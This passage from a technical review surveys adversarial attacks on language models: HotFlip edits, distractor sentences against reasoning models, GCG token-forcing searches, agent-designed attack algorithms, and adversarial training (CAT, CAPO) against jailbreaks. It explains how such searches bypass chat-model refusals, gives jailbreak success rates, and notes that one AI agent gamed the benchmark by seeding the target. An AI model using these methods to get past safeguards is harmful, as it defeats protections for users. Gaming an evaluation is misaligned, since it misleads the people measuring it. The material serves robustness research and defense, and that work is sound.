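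The first tests used six kinds of noise, applied without searching for the most damaging edits. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2. Loss is averaged per token and was 3.92 on unaltered text. Output divergence is the edit distance between the text the model generates after the clean passage and the text it generates after the altered one, divided by the length of the longer output, so 0 means the outputs are identical.

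| Noise | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| typos (neighbouring keys) | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| synonyms from WordNet | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

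Typos in 5% of characters changed about half of the output, with no attacker involved. The edits in each row are not equally severe, however, because changing 5% of characters damages more than a fifth of five-letter words, while the synonym row changes only 5% of words.

The searched edits came from a version of HotFlip:

1. Choose 5% or 30% of the token positions at random.
2. At each position, shortlist the 50 tokens with the highest gradient scores.
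3. Run the model on each of the 50 and keep the one that raises the loss most. If none of them raises it, leave the original token in place.

For every replacement the attack made, Chan and colleagues put a random token at the same position in another copy of the passage. The two copies therefore have edits in the same places and differ only in the tokens inserted.

| Model | Loss at 5%: searched / random | Loss at 30%: searched / random | Divergence at 5%: searched / random | Divergence at 30%: searched / random |
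|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 / 4.81 | 11.03 / 8.52 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 / 4.54 | 9.87 / 8.41 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 / 4.38 | 10.68 / 8.35 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 / 4.29 | 10.34 / 8.29 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 / 4.22 | 10.09 / 8.87 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 / 3.92 | 9.80 / 8.61 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.57 |

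Searched tokens did more damage than random tokens in every case, but random tokens were enough to cause most of that damage. For the smallest GPT-2 at 30%, random tokens raised the loss by 4.60 from its clean value and searched tokens raised it by 7.11, so random tokens produced about 65% of the searched rise. At 30%, random tokens also produced around 90% of the output divergence that searched tokens did in all six models. The search made more difference to the output at 5%, where it increased divergence by a third or more over random tokens.

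The loss figures probably overstate the harm. Chan and colleagues appear to calculate the loss over the whole altered passage, including the inserted tokens, so an improbable token raises the loss even if the model handles the rest of the passage normally. Output divergence doesn't have this problem, and its gaps are smaller.

They also examined the internal vectors of the smallest GPT-2 at the 30% rate. One measure, centred kernel alignment, is higher when the vectors for the clean and altered passages have more similar geometry. Another estimates the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. Searched edits left the vectors less similar to the clean ones than random edits did, and raised the intrinsic dimension more. This comparison is sounder than one between typos and synonyms, because replacing one token with another keeps every later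 token in its place. A typo can split a word into several tokens, and centred kernel alignment then compares vectors for different parts of the text.

The searched token is the best of 50 candidates, while the random token is a single draw, so part of the difference may come from having more tries rather than from the gradient. Testing 50 random tokens at each position would separate the effect of more tries from that of the gradient. It would also show the upper end of the random losses, for which the study reports only means and standard deviations across passages.

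### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Replacing 30% of the tokens in a passage ruins it for human readers too. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, left the original text intact and added a sentence to it. They attacked reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Their perturbation set contained mathematics problems with extra text before or after them, provided the correct answer stayed the same.

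The main target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose long answers make it slow and expensive to attack repeatedly. They therefore searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same developer that is not a reasoning model. The search used no gradients:

1. GPT-4o adds some words to a problem, checks whether the problem still means the same, and corrects its own revision.
2. DeepSeek V3 solves the altered problem.
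3. A judge model compares the solution with the known answer. If the solution is correct, GPT-4o receives the record of failed attempts and tries again, for up to 20 rounds.

Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong before any edits. The search succeeded on 574 of the remaining 1,618, or 35%. R1 answered 114 of those 574 altered problems incorrectly, a transfer rate of about 20%. They then checked the 114 by hand. Only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 errors.

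From these they picked three additions that fit any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer could be around 175. They tested each on 225 problems with R1 and with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows how many times more often each model was wrong, assuming the published results list the sentences in the same order as the published examples.

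| Model | Savings advice | Cats | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The abstract describes the last column as an increase of more than 300%, but a threefold rate is a 200% increase. It also states that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but neither figure in the cat column supports this.

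The last column also needs caution because it counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which makes it a maximum over a perturbation set of three. R1's error rate was 4.5%, compared with a reference rate of 1.5%. But three independent attempts, each with a 1.5% chance of error, would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time even if the added sentences had no effect. Errors cluster on hard problems, so the real figure for three plain attempts would be lower. Rajeev and colleagues do not explain whether their reference rate allows for the extra attempts. The counts are also small, at about three of 225 problems for the 1.5% rate and about ten for the 4.5% rate.

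The effect on the length of the answers looks larger:

| Model | Over 1.5 times the original length | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

In a geometry problem whose correct answer was 61, adding the question about 175 lengthened R1's response from 2,346 to 16,420 tokens. The response ended with 175 and gave the suggestion in the problem as a reason. Unlike the remark about cats, the question is relevant to the problem, because it gives a false hint. Reasoning models also vary in how much they write for the same problem, and the table does not include a second run of the unaltered problem for comparison.

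Rajeev and colleagues also didn't test irrelevant sentences chosen at random, so their results can't show whether the search found unusually harmful sentences or whether any irrelevant sentence would have been as harmful.

They revised the study in July 2025. *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary by the software company Weights & Biases, seems to describe the revised version. It mentions 1,000 grade-school problems and errors that were up to 700% more likely in some cases. According to the summary, telling the model to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors without eliminating them, and further training helped some models but did not protect them against new sentences.

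### Distractors and newer models

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested more recent models, so its results better reflect how the leading ones behave. Adding unnecessary steps to a chain of reasoning supplied with the problem changed the accuracy of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by at most one percentage point, while the older GPT-4o mini lost four points.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used much stranger changes in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They rewrote problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 fixed ways, such as reversing the word order or alternating the words of two problems, and told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which lowers its measured accuracy but doesn't show that the changes misled it. Five models with openly available parameters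 did worse, with average accuracy losses of up to 54%.

Smaller open models vary in how well they handle irrelevant information. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to four-step deduction problems. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 9 billion still solved every problem with 128 extra rules, while the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64 extra rules. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting information to mathematics problems in Bengali, which lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points. They still did better than standard models but used about five times as many tokens.

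*Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers a partial explanation. When a language model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. The paper found that distracting tokens received much more attention in wrong answers than in correct ones. This is a correlation, and a model may also attend to a distractor to rule it out.

Distractors that contain numbers can change the meaning of a question, just as synonyms can change the meaning of a review. If the distractor in a question about the price of 20 apples is that four of them are bruised, a sensible person might leave those four out. Some of the lost accuracy in such tests may therefore come from reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. Rajeev and colleagues likewise found that 40% of the altered problems they checked no longer meant the same as the originals.

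These benchmarks give each model the same prepared changes, so they measure something close to an average over those changes. None repeats the search by Rajeev and colleagues against a newer model. Sentences found on DeepSeek V3 in early 2025 are unlikely to be the worst case for a model released a year later, so a low error rate on them would be weak evidence of robustness.

### What a failed search proves

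Whatever altered prompt x̂ a search returns, it is a member of S, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum:

L(θ, x̂, y) ≤ max over x′ ∈ S of L(θ, x′, y)

The loss a search finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, because anyone can run the altered prompt and see the result. If an attack fails, either the model has no weakness in S or the search missed one.

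Chan and colleagues measured this effect by varying the length of the shortlist for the smallest GPT-2. With a single candidate, the attack simply took the token with the highest gradient score, and the loss at the 30% rate was 8.91, compared with 8.52 for random tokens. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that worst-case tokens are hardly worse than random ones. With the same model and perturbation set, the loss rose to about 11 with 50 candidates and 11.65 with 100.

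Even the longest shortlist covers only 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and the attack chose its positions at random. Jin and colleagues found that their attack, TextFooler, lost most of its strength when it changed words in random order, which suggests that choosing positions at random substantially weakened this attack too. The true maximum for GPT-2 is probably well above 11.65.

A weak search can also distort comparisons between models. At the 30% rate, the gap between searched and random tokens was about 1.2 for the two Qwen models and between 1.5 and 2.5 for the GPT-2 models. Qwen may be more robust, but the search may also have been weaker, because Qwen's vocabulary is about three times as large and 50 candidates cover a smaller share of it. Chan and colleagues caution that the different tokenizers limit comparisons between the two families.

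Increasing the search effort until the loss stops rising is a sensible precaution. By the end of the shortlist experiment, each extra candidate added only about 0.01 to the loss, compared with 0.22 at the start. Once the loss levels off, more of the same kind of search would find little, but a different kind may still succeed. For example, a search that changes one token at a time and keeps only changes that raise the loss will miss a pair of replacements that raises it only when both are made. Maloyan therefore treats an attack success rate as an estimate of vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks.

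Testers can also try a search on a model whose weaknesses they already know. Maloyan did this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition whose organisers had planted backdoors for others to find. With full access to the parameters, the search found strings that set off the planted behaviour about 99% of the time. But most of these strings were not the planted triggers. The search recovered about 17% of those, against a baseline of 14%. A developer who blocked every string the search found would probably have left most of the original triggers working.

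## Searching for a token string that forces a chosen output

The attacks described so far start from an existing text and make a model's answer to it worse. An attacker can also choose an output and search for a string of tokens that makes a language model write it. The string doesn't have to resemble anything or make sense to a reader. Only its length in tokens is fixed, and it can come before or after other text or be the whole prompt.

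### The token-forcing loss

This is a targeted attack whose target is a sequence of tokens instead of a label. Let t₁, …, t_T be the target, c the rest of the prompt and x the string that the attacker controls. The attacker looks for the x that minimises the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −∑ log p(tᵢ | c, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, T

Each term is the loss on one target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The attacker appends the target to the prompt, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each target token, so the model doesn't have to generate any text during the search.

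Suppose the target is "It is raining", with one token per word. After some candidate string, the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" a probability of 0.2 after "It", and "raining" a probability of 0.1 after "It is". The three losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and they sum to 4.61. The model would write the whole phrase with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and −log 0.01 is also 4.61. If another string raises the last probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 3.22 and the phrase becomes four times as likely.

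Most experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. A total loss below 0.69 then guarantees that the model writes the target, because the target tokens' probabilities multiply to more than 0.5. Each one must therefore exceed 0.5, which makes each target token the most probable at its step. Above 0.69 the target may still appear, since a probability of 0.2 is enough if every other token at that step has a lower one.

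### From universal triggers to greedy coordinate gradient

The search methods for this problem grew out of attacks on classifiers. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a universal trigger, a short string that produces a chosen prediction when placed in front of any text in a dataset. They minimised the average loss on the chosen label:

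min over x of the average, over texts s in the dataset, of L(θ, x + s, y′)

Here x + s means the trigger followed by the text. The search starts with a trigger made of a repeated filler word, such as "the". It averages the gradient over a batch of texts, ranks replacement tokens with the score from HotFlip, and uses beam search to choose among the highest-ranked.

Adding a one-word trigger to the front of each film review reduced one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Three words reduced it to 29.1% and ten words to 13%. Triggers also worked on models that the search had not used. Wallace and colleagues used two entailment models to find single words that made sentence pairs look unrelated or contradictory. On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, each of the five best words cut a third model's accuracy from 90.9% to about 1% or less.

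For text generation, they aimed for text similar in content to a set of samples instead of a single fixed target. GPT-2 continues a user's text grammatically, so they thought it impossible to force one specific output regardless of what the user had written. Their loss added up log(1 − p) over the target tokens instead of −log p, where p is a token's probability. Both losses fall as p rises, but at different rates. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers −log p by 0.69 and log(1 − p) by only 0.12, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers them by 0.18 and 0.22. The token-forcing loss, −log p, therefore falls fastest when the least likely token becomes more likely, which suits an exact target because one wrong token spoils it.

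In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues applied the token-forcing loss to fixed targets in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which became the standard method. It extends AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for improving prompts on ordinary tasks. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, studied it largely on harmless sentences, with strings of 20 tokens. Each round has three steps:

1. Use the gradient to shortlist, for every position, the 256 tokens that should lower the loss most.
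2. Make 256 copies of the string, replace a token in each with a random choice from the shortlist for its position, and run the model to get the exact loss of each copy.
3. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

As in HotFlip, the gradient gives only an estimate, so GCG uses it only to shortlist replacements for testing. The 20 shortlists contain 5,120 replacements, and each round tests at most 5% of them. The best copy replaces the current string even if its loss is higher, so the search can move away from a string that no single replacement improves.

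Cherepanova and Zou ran 1,000 rounds per target, or 256,000 evaluations of the model. The usual setting of 500 rounds with 512 candidates uses the same number of evaluations. Each source's 200 targets took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, or half an hour per target. The table shows how often the model's greedy output contained the exact target. Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat are open chat models from 2023.

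| Source of the target | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, opening text | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Company emails, first sentence | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

With the smaller Llama model, AutoPrompt succeeded on 15% of the Wikipedia targets, compared with 40% for GCG. GCG succeeded less often on longer targets. With the smaller Vicuna model, it forced 91% of targets of up to 10 tokens but fewer than 20% of those longer than 22 tokens. With the smaller Llama model, those rates were 71% and less than 10%. Giving GCG 30 attack tokens instead of 20 raised its success rate on Wikipedia targets with the Llama model from 40% to 67%.

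The successful strings look like gibberish, but they differ from random tokens. On average, they contain about two tokens from the target. Strings for Wikipedia targets often include "wiki", although it never occurs in those targets. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful strings fail.

Searches of this kind can also defeat the safeguards of chat models, which is why researchers have published so many variants of GCG.

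### Optimising a distribution over tokens

GCG moves from one real string to another. A continuous relaxation instead replaces the choice between tokens with a mixture of them, so that ordinary gradient descent works. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, GBDA, for attacking text classifiers. GBDA optimises a table Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities, so the table describes a distribution over texts instead of a single text.

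The model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

e(π) = ∑ πⱼ e(j), summed over all tokens j

If "good" has the embedding (1, 0) and "decent" has (1.5, 0.5), an equal mixture of the two has (1.25, 0.25). This vector isn't the embedding of either word, but the loss is still defined there and changes smoothly as the probabilities of the two words change.

The attacker eventually needs real tokens, so the search should favour mixtures that are nearly pure. GBDA adds random numbers g from a Gumbel distribution to the scores before it computes the probabilities:

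πⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / ∑ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/τ), with the sum over all tokens v

The temperature τ controls how close the mixture is to a single token. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1.0 and 0.5, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure approaches drawing one token at random from the distribution.

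Guo and colleagues added two penalties to the loss, one for text that has low probability under a language model and one for text that differs in meaning from the original. Their attack lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 3.5%. But a mixture of tokens can have a low loss even when the real tokens in it don't. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some samples may fail even after the optimisation succeeds, so they draw samples until one fools the classifier or they reach a limit.

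### When the search fails

As with the earlier attacks, a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable string exists. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses control theory to describe which outputs a prompt can force. For a given text, the reachable set contains every output that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce.

A search for prompts of up to 10 tokens, placed in front of Wikipedia passages, found one that made the passage's true next token the model's most probable output in more than 97% of cases. Many of these cases are easy because the model often already gives that token a high probability. When targets were instead drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, from the most to the least likely token, the search succeeded for 46% of them on Falcon-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Among the targets it reached, the unlikely ones needed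 prompts about as long as the likely ones did.

The remaining 54% could be unreachable or just hard to find. Bhargava and colleagues proved a condition under which no prompt of a given length can produce a particular output, but it applies only to a single self-attention layer, the part of the network that combines information across tokens. A full model stacks many such layers with other operations in between.

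### Random targets with a known solution

An experiment in *Claudini* (2026) largely avoids this uncertainty by setting a task that should have a solution. The target is 10 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The attacker freely chooses a 15-token prompt, which has room for the target and a short instruction to repeat it.

The extra length matters because random tokens can't be compressed. Under greedy decoding each input string produces one output, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, strings of nine tokens could produce at most one in 150,000 of the possible 10-token targets. Random targets also have no content for a search to exploit, whereas "wiki" helps produce encyclopedia sentences.

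Each method could use up to 10^17 floating-point operations per target. By the paper's formula, one evaluation of 25 tokens on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 × 10^11 operations, so the limit allows roughly 290,000 evaluations, close to the 256,000 in a standard GCG run. The researchers tested 33 earlier methods after removing components that only make sense for defeating safeguards. They then tuned the settings of 25 of these methods with Optuna, an automatic search program, using 100 trials for each.

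They also had AI agents design new algorithms. Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of the earlier methods, then repeatedly wrote a new variant, ran it on five random targets and read the results. It ran 100 such experiments, first on Qwen2.5 7B, then on Llama 2 7B and finally on Gemma 7B. The table gives the average loss on new targets for some of the methods, including v82, which tied with another agent-designed method for the lowest average. The design process did not use Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3 8B.

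| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| Universal triggers | 12.01 | 8.12 | 8.99 | 4.73 | 7.29 | 8.23 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
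| I-GCG-LSGM, best earlier method | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| I-GCG, best after tuning | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| v82, designed by Claude | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The losses are evidently averages per target token. If Qwen gave each of its roughly 150,000 tokens the same probability, the loss would be 11.9 per token and 119 for the whole target. The universal-trigger search did no better than this uniform baseline on Qwen. GCG's loss of 7.62 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.05% for each target token, and v82's loss of 0.27 corresponds to about 76%.

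Another agent, GPT-5.5, produced a variant called v13 that starts the search with the target already in the string. Its loss on new targets was 0.04, which is direct evidence that low-loss strings exist for Qwen. The researchers excluded v13 from the main comparison because it exploits the task without improving the search, but its result shows that almost all of GCG's loss on Qwen comes from its weak search.

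The case is less clear for Llama 2. Every method in the table left a loss of at least 3 on this model, and the agent's method did worse than ordinary GCG. Llama 2 may also respond less well to an instruction to repeat the target, perhaps because it tends to start with an introductory phrase of its own. When Cherepanova and Zou asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat to repeat a Wikipedia sentence, the average loss was 1.9 per token, compared with 0.09 for Vicuna of the same size. Some of the remaining loss could therefore come from the model, although GCG strings reduced the loss on such sentences to 0.60.

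Cherepanova and Zou had also used GCG on random targets and succeeded less than 3% of the time. They took this as evidence that models are harder to steer towards text to which they assign low probability. The results on Qwen suggest another explanation, that GCG is poor at finding strings that produce such targets.

The low losses on Gemma 2 2B don't show that it is the least robust model, because evaluating a smaller model takes less compute and the same compute budget allows about three times as many evaluations.

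More attempts do not explain the agent's advantage, since Optuna had 2,500 trials in total. The best agent-designed methods combined ADC, a continuous relaxation from 2024, with a way of rescaling gradients inside the model that comes from a variant of GCG. ADC optimises several mixtures in parallel and narrows each one as it gets more target tokens right. If a mixture gets three target tokens wrong on average, ADC keeps 2³ = 8 candidate tokens at each position, and if it gets none wrong, ADC keeps one. The mixture ends up close to a real string, which reduces the problem that Guo and colleagues described. GBDA is also a relaxation but had the worst average in the table, so how a method returns to real tokens matters more than whether it uses a relaxation. GBDA was designed for a different task, though, and adapting it may have weakened it.

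An agent based on another model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination and reached a loss of 0.24 on Qwen. *Claudini* describes most of the progress as recombination and tuning, with few new ideas. Agents did much better with the library of earlier methods. On the targets used during design, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the library and 2.12 when it started from GCG alone, even with internet access. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 1.06 and 6.03.

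### What a low loss leaves open

GPT-5.5's shortcut also exposes a weakness in the objective, because a model makes no mistake when it repeats ten tokens that the prompt asks for. The perturbation set limits the string's length but not its meaning, so it includes plain requests as well as gibberish, and a low loss may only show that the model follows instructions. In the attacks on film reviews, the altered text was supposed to keep its meaning, so a changed label was an error. Wallace and colleagues had a similar problem with their triggers and banned words that express sentiment, because adding "amazing" to a negative review doesn't test the classifier.

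Cherepanova and Zou took a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and searched for strings that would make it write each of 60 short texts about them. They succeeded with 36% of the texts, compared with 66% for the original model. These successes could mean that the model still has the knowledge, but the strings may have supplied part of the answer, since 20 tokens can hold much of a short sentence.

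Some researchers restrict the form of the string. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produces triggers that people find natural, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim, because simple checks can detect ungrammatical ones. The penalties in GBDA serve a similar purpose. Such limits make an attack harder to notice, but a fluent string can be a plain request. Whether a request counts as an attack depends on who is entitled to make it. "Repeat these words" is an ordinary instruction from a user, but an attack if a stranger has hidden it in a document the user wants summarised.

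The choice of target causes a second problem. An attacker usually wants a kind of behaviour and can't write out the full response in advance, and long targets are hard to force anyway. The target is therefore usually an opening phrase that the attacker hopes will lead to the behaviour. Suppose the aim is a summary in French and the target is "Voici un résumé" ("Here is a summary"). One string gives this opening a probability of 90%, but the model then continues in French only 10% of the time. Another gives the opening a probability of 1%, but 60% of the model's responses are French summaries that begin in other ways. The first string succeeds through this opening 9% of the time, while the second succeeds at least 60% of the time. A search that minimises the loss will still choose the first, because its loss is 0.11 and the second's is 4.6.

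Even when the target is a fixed sentence, the success rate depends on what counts as a match. Cherepanova and Zou got the smaller Vicuna model to produce 66% of the Wikipedia targets exactly, but the rate rose to 80% when they counted any output whose embedding was very similar to the target's. In one failed attempt, the model described the right album but attributed it to the wrong band. That output would be good enough for an attacker who only wanted text about the album, but not for one who wanted the correct fact.

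Some methods replace the fixed target with a reward from a judge that scores the whole response. *Claudini* removed such components for the random-target task, where they have no use, and cautions that a low rank on this task doesn't mean a method is weak in its original setting.

The average loss is also an imperfect measure of the algorithms themselves. In a later test, the researchers used the methods to try to make a different model, with 70 billion parameters, write one fixed word instead of answering a user's request. The agent-designed v82 succeeded every time. GPT-5.5's best ordinary variant, which had a loss of 2.10 on the random targets, succeeded 92% of the time. The shortcut variant v13 had a loss of only 0.04 but succeeded less often than the best tuned earlier method, which succeeded 82% of the time.

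## Training a language model on worst-case noise in its embeddings

A developer who trains a model can change its embeddings directly, so noise added during training never has to correspond to text. That spares adversarial training the slow search over tokens, which would otherwise have to run for every batch of examples. For images, Mądry and colleagues wrote the training problem as:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

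The inner step finds the allowed noise that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer step adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the noisy input. Training alternates between the two steps because each update to θ can change which noise is worst.

For a language model, x is the sequence of embeddings. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) adds noise to the embeddings rather than to the one-hot vectors that identify the words, because adversarial training makes small changes to many entries at once and a one-hot vector is almost entirely zeros. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, adding 0.01 to every entry would blend a little of every word into the input.

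### One inner step

The usual limit is on the ℓ2 length of the noise added to each embedding. A common shortcut, which *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) also uses, is to treat the loss as linear around the embedding. The worst change of length ε then points along the gradient g:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the gradient is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1. The gradient's length is 5, so δ = 0.1 × (3/5, 4/5) = (0.06, 0.08). The estimated rise in the loss is 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. The change (0.08, −0.06) has the same length but does not change the estimated loss. The fast gradient sign method would give (0.1, 0.1) and an estimated rise of 0.7, but that change has a length of about 0.14, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit of 0.1.

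The outer step computes the loss at the shifted embedding and updates θ as in ordinary training. The estimated rise in loss equals ε times the length of the gradient, so this training penalises large gradients and tends to flatten the loss around the training examples.

### Noise as an aid to accuracy

Researchers first used this method to improve classifiers, not to defend them against attacks. Miyato and colleagues added worst-case noise to the word embeddings of a recurrent network during training and got the best results at the time on several text classification benchmarks. They also reported that the network overfitted less and learned better embeddings.

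*FreeLB* (2019) studied how well models generalise, explicitly leaving security aside. In language models, unlike in image classifiers, adversarial training seemed to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs as well as robustness. FreeLB takes several gradient steps per example and trains on the noisy copy from every step, which takes no more computation than training on the last copy alone. It improved the best models of 2019 on many language-understanding tasks.

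### Continuous adversarial training of chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, but token searches such as GCG can find strings that undo the refusals. To defend against this, R2D2 trains models on strings found by GCG, which takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which trains on worst-case noise in the embeddings instead.

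Each training example has a request x, a safe answer y and an unwanted answer ŷ. For a shop's chatbot, x might ask for the staff discount code, and ŷ would reveal it. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The inner step is a targeted attack, which looks for the noise that makes the unwanted answer most likely:

δ* = the δ that minimises −log p(ŷ | x + δ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

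CAT approximates δ* with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The outer step then lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

- toward loss: −log p(y | x + δ*)
- away loss: log p(ŷ | x + δ*)
- utility loss: −log p(yᵤ | xᵤ), for an ordinary request xᵤ and its answer yᵤ

Suppose that under the noise the safe answer has a probability of 0.2 and the unwanted one 0.5. The toward loss is then 1.61 and the away loss −0.69. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.01, the losses fall to 0.51 and −4.61. The away loss can fall without limit as the unwanted answer's probability approaches zero. In early trials it tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each loss, below which further decreases count very little. The threshold for the away loss was usually −5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%.

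The utility loss protects the model's usefulness. Without it, a model can satisfy the other two losses by refusing everything. The utility loss uses ordinary conversations without noise, and CAT trains on seven of them for every harmful request.

A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, p₀, which sees the request without noise:

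h = log [p(y | x + δ*) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ*) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the loss is lowest when the odds of the safe answer over the unwanted one are about 7.4 times what they were in the original model. The loss rises again when h exceeds 2, so training does not push the model to refuse ever more strongly.

### Costs and results

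R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model, counting both forward and backward, to update one adversarial example, while CAT needs 20. Over the whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their headline figure of 299 times less computation compares CAPO with R2D2. For CAT, the ratio is about 708. Part of the saving comes from running fewer training steps on smaller batches.

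They tested the models on 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The "harmless" column shows how many of 40 innocent requests, phrased like the harmful ones, the model answered. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Training | MMLU | Harmless | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success |
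|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | none | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| | CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | none | 38.9% | 100% | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 38.3% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 37.5% | 100% | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| | CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
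| Zephyr 7B | none | 60.3% | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 56.7% | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| | R2D2 | 61.7% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
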